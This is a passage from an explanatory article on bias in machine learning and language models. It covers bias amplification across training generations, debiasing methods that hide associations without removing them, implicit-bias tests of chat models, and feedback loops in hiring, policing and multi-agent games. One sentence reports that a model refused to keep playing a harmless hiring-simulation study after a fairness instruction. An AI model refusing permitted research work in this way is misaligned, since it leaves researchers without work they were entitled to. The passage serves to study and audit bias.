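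Larger groups are fairly safe from being lost by chance, but they can still shrink when a generator's settings favour likely outputs. Developers often choose such settings because they make text more coherent. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the data and the settings square the odds at each generation. The group's share then falls to 16%, 3% and 0.1% over three generations, an example of bias amplification. *Data Feedback Loops*, an analysis of models that train on records of earlier models' outputs, similarly concludes that the growth of bias is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

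Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured how a gender gap grew over five rounds of training. They first trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by imitating three examples. In some runs, the same model kept training on its own text. In others, each round restarted from the base model, so only the data carried over.

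To measure the gap, the researchers had the model choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as physician for a nurse. For each profession, they compared how often the model was right for men and for women, then averaged the squared differences across all professions.

| How the rounds worked | Gap before | Gap after five rounds | General knowledge test after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
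| Same model, continued biographies | 13.2 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Same model, imitated examples | 13.2 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| New start each round, continued biographies | 13.2 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| New start each round, imitated examples | 13.2 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

The knowledge score was 42.1% before the first round. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. This holds for the first round, when the gap in the first row rose to 15.8 and the knowledge score barely changed, but by the fifth round the model had also lost much of its ability. In the second row, the gap reached 18.8 by round two and then shrank. By the end, this model's knowledge score was about what guessing would produce on a four-option test. A model that guesses makes similar errors for men and women, so the smaller gap is not a sign of fairness.

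The runs that restarted the model each round are better evidence that the data carry the bias, because changes to the model's parameters could not accumulate. When the same model kept training, the gaps also moved in stereotyped directions, with female nurses and male professors becoming easier to recognise. But the gap sometimes rose or fell by several points between rounds, so the differences between the last two rows mean little. A model with half a billion parameters may also behave differently from a large one.

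None of these rounds mixed new human-written text with the model's output. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which keeping enough human data prevented or slowed the general loss of quality. It would take a separate test to find out whether this also keeps the gender gap from growing, since the human biographies already contained a gap.

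## Debiasing that hides an association without removing it

Developers can try to remove a model's bias by editing its representations or by training it to give fair answers. They usually check the result with one measure of bias. That measure can fall to zero while the association stays in the model, where a different test can still find it.

### Removing gender from word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. An algorithm computes these vectors from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" gives a direction, g, that roughly represents gender. Researchers measure how strongly another word's vector, w, leans towards "he" or "she" with the dot product w·g, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in w and g and adding up the results.

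In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed subtracting this component from every word that is not gendered by definition, as "mother" is:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

If g has length 1, then w′·g = w·g − w·g = 0, so the measured bias disappears. The table shows this for made-up two-dimensional vectors and g = (1, 0).

| Word | Before | w·g | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | (0, 0.8) |
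| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.7) | −0.5 | (0, 0.7) |
| engineer | (0.5, −0.7) | 0.5 | (0, −0.7) |
| captain | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | (0, −0.8) |

None of the corrected words leans towards "he" or "she", but the second number still separates the stereotypically female jobs from the stereotypically male ones. Real word vectors often have hundreds of numbers, so such a pattern can remain in many more places.

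Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for remaining gender associations in vectors corrected by this projection. They also tested a method that trains new vectors with most of the gender information in one number, which the developer then drops. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before the correction and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters by similarity, without gender labels. Separately, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict which way each had leaned, and tested it on 4,000 others.

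| | Clusters match gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Separate gender number | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The grouping survives because the corrections leave most similarities between words unchanged. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", even though it is no longer closer to "she" than to "he".

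The clustering result somewhat overstates the problem. The 1,000 words were the most extreme in the vocabulary and included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would end up together because of their meaning, even without a stereotype. The results for professions are less open to this objection. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, both before and after the projection. The correlation between this count and the profession's own original bias was 0.747 before the projection and 0.606 after it.

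They did not test whether a model trained on the corrected vectors would treat men and women differently. They argue that it easily could, because a CV classifier can learn to favour one stereotypically male word and then extend the preference to similar words. The verbs on Amazon's CVs caused the same problem, but here the proxies are in the vectors.

### Training against a critic

A developer who does not know which direction to remove can train the model against a critic that learns to predict the attribute. This method reduced bias amplification in the image experiments described earlier.

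Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied it to tweets. Their models predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The data had equal numbers from each group for each label, so guessing the group would be right 50% of the time. When the model predicted sentiment and the critic predicted race, the critic's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which suggested that the model had lost all information about race. The researchers then froze the model and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and on the same tweets as the critic. The attacker predicted race with 56.0% accuracy.

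| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The critic scored around 50% in every case. Training against it removed some information, but the amount varied. For sentiment and race, the attacker's advantage over guessing fell from 14.5 points to 6.0, while for gender it fell only from 10.1 points to 8.5.

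The critic's score is misleading because the model only has to fool the current critic. It can rearrange the information faster than the critic can adapt, while a new classifier trained afterward has time to learn the final arrangement. When the main task was predicting sentiment, using five critics at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten the model could no longer learn the main task. The race labels came from a system that relied on the writers' locations and words, so the classifier may have been detecting dialect as much as race.

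An auditor can avoid this mistake by training a new attacker after the model is finished, preferably on new data. On tweets not used in training, Elazar and Goldberg's attacker did even better, at 59.7%. Wang and colleagues also trained new attackers in their experiments with photographs, so their results do not depend on the critic's score.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaced training a model against a critic with a formula. The formula changes a representation as little as possible while giving every group the same average. For an attribute with two groups, it removes at most one direction, as the word-vector projection does, but it calculates that direction from the data and accounts for correlations between the numbers in the representation.

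A linear score has the form a·x + b, where x is the representation, so its average for a group is a·(the group's average representation) + b. If two groups have the same average representation, every linear score has the same average for both. Belrose and colleagues proved that, in this case, no linear predictor of the attribute can do better than giving everyone the same prediction, under any convex loss, which includes the usual ones. They also proved that only equal averages give this protection.

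The guarantee does not cover nonlinear models. Suppose a representation is a single number, which is 0 for every man, −1 for half the women and +1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both sexes, so the erasure is perfect by the linear standard. But the number's square is 0 for every man and 1 for every woman, and a small neural network could learn to compute it. This is how sex could remain almost perfectly readable after linear erasure in one of the medical-imaging models described earlier.

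The guarantee does not cover decisions with a cut-off either. If an employer used the same number as a score and accepted everyone above 0.5, it would accept half the women and none of the men, although the two groups have the same average score. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to calculate the erasure. For new people, it holds at best approximately.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using representations from BERT, a pre-trained language model. They used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. For each profession, they measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier was right, then combined the gaps across professions by taking the square root of their average square.

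| | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure more than halved the gap and reduced accuracy slightly. But refitting the profession classifier to the erased representations undid about 65% of the improvement. A developer who publishes erased representations for others to build on should therefore expect results closer to the last row.

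### Gender within a profession

A linear classifier could bring back much of the gap even though no linear classifier could detect gender. This is likely because the gap compares men and women in the same profession, while LEACE equalises their averages across all professions.

Suppose 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, while 20 of 100 men are nurses and 80 are surgeons. The representation has two numbers: one is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and the other is 1 for women and 0 for men. Apart from a constant, LEACE leaves only

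profession − 0.6 × gender,

where 0.6 is the difference between 80% and 20%.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1 |
| Surgeons | −0.6 | 0 |

The average is 0.2 for both women and men, but anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can now tell the person's gender from the number. Female nurses and male surgeons are only 0.4 apart, so a classifier with noisy data would confuse these two groups most often.

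He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the task and the attribute are associated. Suppose men and women in the same profession did have the same average, m₁ for nurses and m₀ for surgeons. In the example, the difference between all women and all men would then be

(0.8 − 0.2) × (m₁ − m₀).

This is zero only if m₁ = m₀, in which case the average no longer distinguishes nurses from surgeons. A developer can therefore equalise the averages overall or within each profession, but doing both removes the linear information about professions.

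He and colleagues looked for the remaining information in four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from a collection of celebrity photographs. In all four models, one attribute was still detectable after LEACE among photographs with the same value of the other. The more strongly two attributes were associated, the more an ordinary audit of the whole dataset differed from an audit within each category.

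The same problem appeared in chest X-rays from a hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a common treatment for the condition. A chest tube is private medical information rather than a protected attribute, but the mathematics is the same. After LEACE was applied to the representations, an attacker using them alone was worse at guessing who had a chest tube than one who knew only the diagnosis, so the erasure seemed to have worked. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the chest tube was still detectable from the representations.

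He and colleagues also propose a version of LEACE that equalises averages within each category of the task. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE, without revealing much more about chest tubes within each diagnosis. This version does not hide what the task categories themselves reveal. In the nursing example, profession alone distinguishes women from men with an AUC of 0.8.

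Developers who define fairness as equal average scores for all women and all men need the ordinary method, while those who define it as equal average scores for women and men with the same true label need the newer one.

### Attempts at nonlinear erasure

Erasing everything that a nonlinear model could detect is much harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this largely an open problem and warns that nonlinear edits may damage unrelated information. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can guarantee such erasure without destroying useful content, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and nobody could find and remove it.

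Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report the most progress. Their method searches for a function of the representation and a function of the attribute whose values rise and fall together. In the example with men at 0 and women at −1 or +1, the square of the representation is such a function. A series of small networks then changes the representation to weaken these links while preserving functions that help with the task. In tests on biographies, earlier nonlinear methods left men and women distinguishable within each profession, while the new method made their representations overlap.

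Task performance still falls as the method removes more of the attribute, though less for representations from more capable language models. The method also has to assume that any link between representation and attribute is fairly smooth, because a limited sample cannot rule out every complicated function. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) describes earlier nonlinear methods as giving only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

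### Language models that pass direct tests

To reduce bias, developers of chat assistants mostly rely on post-training, which rewards fair answers but can leave the associations from pre-training intact. Debiasing word embeddings by projection similarly leaves similarities between words intact.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with GPT-4, which did well on existing benchmarks. For example, it correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ by saying there was not enough information. They then gave eight post-trained models two tests adapted from psychology, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

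The word-association test gives a model two group names, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a list of words, and asks it to write one of the names after each word. Let N(Julia, home) be the number of home-related words that the model assigns to Julia. The bias score is

N(Julia, home) / (all words given to Julia) + N(Ben, work) / (all words given to Ben) − 1.

The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype for every word, 0 if there is no association, and −1 if the model reverses the stereotype for every word. In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven for "girl" were humanities and five of the seven for "boy" were sciences, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives a score of 1.

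In the decision test, the model chooses between two people. In one case, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for lower-status jobs than those with typically white names.

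On average, the models showed bias in both tests for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though not always against the marginalised group, since the results for sexual orientation favoured gay people. The decisions were less biased than the associations. Bai and colleagues' test statistic for about 26,500 decisions implies that about 61% went against the marginalised group, if each decision is counted as either for or against it. The figure for an unbiased model would be 50%.

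Larger models tended to have stronger associations, but size did not predict bias in decisions. The two Claude 3 models' decisions were the most biased, and those of Alpaca 7B and the smallest Llama 2 model were the least. Developers have since replaced all eight models, but newer ones may have similar problems. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) reports that 23 models, including ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, reproduced harmful associations in a test covering ten languages. Giskard, which ran the test, sells AI security services.

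GPT-4's decisions were much less biased when Bai and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. The answer was yes for women studying science 91% of the time and for women studying humanities 100% of the time. A benchmark without comparative questions could therefore miss much of the bias.

### Dialect and simulated people

A prompt can also indicate a group without naming it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models text in African American English or standard American English and asked about the person who had written it (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024). The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the models' associations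 were much more positive. Training with human feedback had improved the direct answers but not the judgments based on dialect.

Many groups have no distinctive dialect, so Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, devised a test that works for any group. A language model first writes a description of a person with a given gender, ethnicity or political outlook, then decides what that person would do in a scenario, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood. The researchers used four scenarios with each of the three types of group, for 12 combinations. They measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of a given decision. For comparison, they also asked each model directly which group a person who had made that decision probably belonged to, with "unknown" as an option.

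| Model | Significant gaps, asked directly | Average gap | Significant gaps, simulated people | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 81 points | 2 of 12 | 7 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 of 12 | 74 points | 10 of 12 | 55 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 of 12 | 0 points | 9 of 12 | 51 points |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 | 8 points | 11 of 12 | 55 points |

Simulated people's choices could differ sharply by race. When the authorities advised against joining a protest, 99 of GPT-4o's 100 Asian characters stayed away, while all the Black and Native American characters joined.

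Li and colleagues conclude that implicit bias has grown as models have advanced. However, GPT-3's low bias figures partly reflect its limited ability, since most of its characters made the same decision whatever their background or situation. The method also encourages stereotyping because, before each character decides, the model is asked to describe how likely that character is to evacuate. Without these scenario-specific descriptions, GPT-4o's evacuation decisions showed no significant gap by gender or ethnicity.

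Some of the gaps also matched real differences between groups. Li and colleagues found six gaps for which several studies of human behaviour gave clear predictions, such as women evacuating more often than men. GPT-4o's characters differed in the predicted direction in all six. The test is good evidence that the model exaggerates differences when it portrays people, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a real applicant.

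### Reasoning time as a measure

Human tests of implicit bias usually measure speed. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and faces using two keys, and many are slower when Black faces share a key with pleasant words than when white faces do. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes a version for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This version measures how much reasoning a model produces. Lai and his colleagues found that models typically reasoned longer about pairings that went against a stereotype.

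An earlier version of the study, *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), found this pattern in OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller open models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers linked to its tendency to reason about bias and stereotypes during the task. A model may write more about a stereotype simply because it recognises it, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that Claude's associations are weaker.

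What speed reveals about people is also uncertain. Dolan (2026) reports in PsyPost on an analysis of 109,000 sessions of the human test, which suggests that conscious efforts to avoid mistakes influence the scores more than automatic prejudice does. This matters most for a test based on reasoning length. Bai and colleagues' test does not rely on the same assumption, because it records which words a model chooses.

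### Whether association tests predict harm

A model that links "boy" with "science" may still treat every applicant fairly, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that research on whether implicit bias predicts behaviour has had mixed results, both for people and for language models. They tested this by having GPT-4 do the word-association task and then make a decision in the same prompt. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high when the association score was one point higher, which is the difference between no association and the strongest possible one. If the chance of a discriminatory decision was 50% with no association, it would be 73% with the strongest.

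This is only moderate evidence that such associations cause harm. The decisions used the same stereotypes as the word lists, and the model made them just after writing out its associations, which could have influenced its choices. Also, few employers would ask an assistant to divide two jobs between two candidates described only by their race.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a more ordinary use, in which a language model decides whom to invite to a job interview. Earlier studies had suggested that simply telling the model not to discriminate could eliminate bias in this task. Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic by adding company names, descriptions of company culture from public careers pages, and requirements such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the anti-bias instructions,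 gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates then appeared in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and in open ones.

The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The word-association results would suggest the opposite, although most of the models were different. An association test can therefore show a developer that direct questions have missed something, but it does not reliably predict which group a particular system will disadvantage. Reading the model's reasoning did not reveal the bias either. The models could infer race from details such as the college a candidate had attended, so removing names from the CVs would not have been enough.

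Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by editing the internal representations of the open models. They found directions that correlated with race and gender, and set the representations to a neutral value along each one while the model processed a CV. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point, with little loss of general ability. They calculated the directions from artificial examples, but the edit also worked on the realistic prompts.

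The edit is linear, like the projection for word vectors, so it may well leave information about race and gender that a nonlinear classifier could recover. The hiring gap nearly disappeared anyway, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the linear part of that information for this decision. One reason to expect this, given by Belrose and colleagues, is that neural networks often seem to represent concepts as linear directions.

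## Biases that form after training, while the system is in use

A hiring system could pass every test described so far and still acquire a bias in its first weeks of use. This can happen when it learns from the results of its own decisions, because it gets results only for the people it chose. If the first few people it chooses from a group happen to do poorly, it can stop choosing people from that group and so never get the results that would correct the bias.

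### How luck turns into a preference

Suppose a system fills a job from two groups whose members each succeed 70% of the time. It hires one person from each group, then always hires from the group with the higher success rate so far.

The two groups' first results differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. When they do, the group that failed has an average of zero. The other group's average can fall, but it can't reach zero because it includes a success, so the system never tries the failed group again. If the system fills 20 kinds of job and keeps a separate record for each, a single failure will exclude one group or the other from about 8 of them (20 × 0.42 = 8.4).

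If both first hires fail, which has a probability of 0.09, the system keeps trying until someone succeeds and then excludes the other group in the same way. This raises the expected number of exclusions to 10.2. If both succeed, the system can still exclude a group later if its average becomes poor, and the group then gets no chance to improve it.

The exclusions don't lower the employer's success rate, because 70% of hires succeed whichever group they come from, so the employer's results contain no sign of a problem. Collecting more data doesn't help, since all the new data are about the favoured group.

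Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Exploiting means choosing what has worked before, and exploring means trying a less familiar option to learn about it. Optimistic starting assumptions can encourage exploration. If the system credits each group with three imaginary successes, a group whose first hire fails has an average of 3/4, or 75%, while the other group has 100%. As real results accumulate, the favourite's average drifts towards 70%. When it falls below 75%, as it eventually must, the other group gets another chance.

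Psychologists had already applied this idea to people. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, argued that sensible choices about whom to interact with can leave a person with false beliefs about whole groups.

### Feedback loops in policing and lending

The same problem affects older prediction systems. If a bank lends only to applicants its model predicts will repay, it learns which of them default but never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

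Predictive policing software has a similar gap in its data, because patrols discover crime only where they go. In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled this with an urn of red and blue balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. The police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates. If 60% of the balls are red, the next ball added has a 60% chance of being red, so on average the share stays at 60% rather than returning to half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of red is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one neighbourhood or the other ends up with at least 90% of the patrols.

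If the red neighbourhood has 50% more crime, a proportional share of patrols would be 60%. Suppose there are equal, large numbers of red and blue balls at the start. When the number of blue balls has grown tenfold, the number of red balls will have grown about 32-fold (10¹·⁵), and red will get 76% of patrols. When blue has grown a hundredfold, red will get 91%. Ensign and colleagues showed that red's share eventually approaches 100%.

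Their remedy is to draw a second ball after each discovery and add a new ball only if the two colours differ. If s is the share of red balls, and r and b are the crime rates in the red and blue neighbourhoods, the chances of adding a ball become

red: s × r × (1 − s), blue: (1 − s) × b × s.

The factor s(1 − s) is the same for both colors, so the new balls arrive in the ratio r to b and the share of red settles at 60%. Crime reports from residents also weaken the loop, but Ensign and colleagues found that these reports don't remove it.

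### A hiring game with invented groups

Language models can get into such loops without retraining. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, asked models to advise the mayor of a fictional city on hiring. The candidates came from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The 20 job titles fell into four classes, based on how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors low on both.

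Each game had 40 rounds. In every round the model received a job to fill and one candidate from each group, chose a candidate, and immediately received the result of the hire, success or failure. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model was not given this information. Its parameters stayed the same, so it could learn only from the earlier rounds, which remained in the conversation.

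Wu and colleagues measured segregation with a stratification index:

SI = 2 − average of H(g), where H(g) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ.

Here pⱼ is the share of group g's hires that went into job class j. H is 2 if the group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one class. The index therefore runs from 0 for no segregation to 2 for complete segregation.

For each score, the last column of the table gives the share of each group's hires that would have to be in one class to produce it, if the rest were spread evenly over the other three.

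| Who chose | Stratification index | Equivalent share in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random choice doesn't score zero, because each group gets only about ten hires, which rarely spread evenly over four classes. The average for the most advanced model of each family was 1.39, well above the score for people.

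Newer and larger models segregated more in all six model families that Wu and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku, which scored no higher than random choice. Models that did better on the BBQ question-answering benchmark also tended to segregate more. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes, which in this game means treating chance results as evidence.

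Two checks mostly count against another explanation, that the models associated the invented names with certain jobs from the start. First, groups often swapped places between games, about as much as when people played. Second, Wu and colleagues asked each model to fill single vacancies with no history, combined 400 of these choices and calculated the index again. The highest score was 0.234, which they compared with 0.25 for random choice.

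But that baseline comes from games with 40 hires. With 400 hires divided evenly between the groups, random choice would score only about 0.02. The 0.234 score came from Claude Sonnet 4 answering directly, and its groups also changed places least between games, so some of its segregation may reflect associations from training. The evidence that the bias formed during the game is much stronger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored under 0.04 without a history.

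Different groups benefit from luck in different games, so an auditor who averaged the results of many games could find little difference between the groups, even if every game was highly segregated.

### What reduced the segregation

Wu and colleagues tried changing the model's settings, the game and the instructions.

| Change | Effect on segregation |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | Slightly lower in most models, often not significantly |
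| More randomness in the model's output | No significant change in three of four models |
| Success rate cut from 90% to 10% | Lower, but rarely below the level of random choice |
| Appeals to fairness or diversity | Sometimes lower |
| A bonus for variety | Below random choice in almost every model |

Lower success rates probably helped because repeated failures gave the models a reason to try other groups. With a 10% success rate for every job, GPT-4o's choices were close to random. But not all real jobs are that difficult. When Wu and colleagues gave each job the success rate that GPT-4o considered realistic, between 6% and 87%, its index was 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

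Three of the changes to the instructions were appeals to values. One added the sentence "Try to be fair in your decisions", another told the model that it valued equality and fairness, and a third described the city as valuing diversity. The fourth change offered extra pay for each hire:

bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from the same group in that class of job).

Suppose a model has hired one Tufa as a doctor and nobody else in that class. A second Tufa would bring an expected 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 points, while a candidate from any other group would bring 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. With this bonus, every model except Gemini spread the jobs more evenly than random choice and than people offered the same bonus. The appeals to values had much less effect, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play after one of them.

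One possible reason is that "fair" is ambiguous. A model that rates Tufas as better doctors might treat it as fair to keep hiring them, whereas the bonus rewards trying somebody else regardless of that rating. But the bonus lowered the number of successful hires in a version where each group really was best at a different class of job. The developer also has to know in advance which groups to track.

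Wu and colleagues also tested whether models could discover real differences between groups. Each group had a 90% success rate in one class of job, and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no difference. The researchers attribute this to a lack of exploration, but the test was also very hard. There were 16 combinations of group and job class, so trying them all equally would have given only 2.5 hires per combination, far too few to tell a 90% success rate from 75%.

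Information about individuals helped more. In another version, models chose which refugees to settle in which Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education, both assigned at random, lowered the index by 0.70 on average and brought most models close to random choice. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by only 0.42. Models apparently relied less on the group when they had another plausible explanation for a success or failure.

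### When decision-makers share their results

If ten managers hire separately, luck may lead each to favour a different group, and their biases may partly cancel out. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) tested the effect of sharing results by having ten managers hire repeatedly from ten equally able groups, either alone or with access to everyone's results.

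GPT-4o agents acting as managers gave each group between 5% and 15% of all hires when they worked alone, but gave about 80% to a single group when they shared results. The effect also appeared among 2,000 human participants, and among simulated managers who followed an explicit statistical learning rule. Sharing results increased inequality without making the simulated managers more successful.

When one group really was better, sharing raised total success by 2.1% for the simulated managers, 4.75% for GPT-4o and 17% for people. A developer who can't tell in advance whether the groups differ therefore can't simply ban sharing. Optimistic starting assumptions, like the imaginary successes in the first example, reduced but did not eliminate the inequality in Gao and Bai's simulations.

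GPT-4o's 80% may partly reflect the processed summaries Gao and Bai gave the agents of how productive each group seemed. They used summaries because the model is poor at numerical inference, but a summary could make a chance difference look more certain than it is.

### A naming game between language models

Agents can also develop a shared preference when they have no candidates to judge and are rewarded only for agreeing with each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 copies of a language model played a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger population.

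All the populations came to agree on a name. In the simplest version, the names were the letters Q and M. When agents had no memory of earlier rounds, tests found no significant preference for either letter. After the agents had played together, M won most of the games:

| Model | Games won by M, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 |

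A fair coin would give a result at least as uneven as Claude's about 8% of the time, so only the three Llama results are convincing.

Ashery and colleagues traced the preference in Llama 3.1 to the agents' third choice. An agent nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, and through the second choice the two letters were still about equally common. But after two mismatches in a row, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. Across all the likely histories, agents chose M 56.3% of the time in their third round. From then on, an agent that chose M was more likely to find a match, which led it to choose M again.

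So each agent had the preference from the start, but it showed only in how the agent responded to certain histories, which is why testing an agent with an empty memory couldn't reveal it. In the hiring game, by contrast, luck decided which group each model favoured. If luck had decided the naming game, Q and M would each have won about half the time.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the models might simply be reproducing what they read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary between models, which is hard to explain by memorisation alone. Ashery and colleagues had also found biased outcomes when the names were random strings of characters. Familiarity with the game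 could explain why the agents reach agreement, but not why they agree on M. The uneven response to past mismatches must still come from training in some way.

### The effect of group size

Letters of the alphabet have no social meaning, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues repeated the game with word pairs such as "straight" and "gay" or "her" and "his" in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations. Games played directly by the models gave similar results.

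In populations of 24, playing together could strengthen or reverse an agent's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. Llama agents initially preferred "straight", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Agents based on all four models started with nearly the same tendencies for "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

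The winning word becomes more predictable as the population grows. If each agent independently chose M with a probability of 56.3%, M would have a majority in about 74% of groups of 25, 90% of groups of 101 and practically all groups of 1,001. Luck can outweigh a slight preference in a small group, but it averages out in a large one. In the simulations, the size at which one word always won ranged from two agents (Llama choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White"). A developer who tests 20 agents could therefore see mixed results and then release 20,000 that all settle on the same word.

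*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a related pattern for opinions. The majority influenced agents' opinions about as strongly, or slightly more strongly, in groups of up to 500 agents than in smaller groups.

Settling on a word is very different from discriminating against someone. City St George's, the London university where Flint works, notes that the bias measured in the game is a mismatch between individual and group preferences, not a departure from human values.

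*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to simulating discrimination by modelling whom agents trust. The simulated agents exchange yes-or-no opinions. A listener trusts a speaker more when they agree, and moves towards the opposite opinion when it distrusts the speaker. These rules alone can split a population into two hostile camps.

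To study discrimination, however, Caticha and colleagues had to add prejudice. They gave every agent an arbitrary label, A or B, and made some agents more tolerant of messages from their own group. If enough agents had a strong enough prejudice, trust and opinions divided along group lines. If the prejudice was very strong, trust depended on the labels, whatever the agents' opinions. In this model, polarisation arose without group bias, but discrimination arose only with it. The agents were also simple mathematical learners. The researchers used a language model only to check the learning rules, and its opinions changed in the predicted direction 95% of the time and its trust 86% of the time.

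### From laboratory games to real decisions

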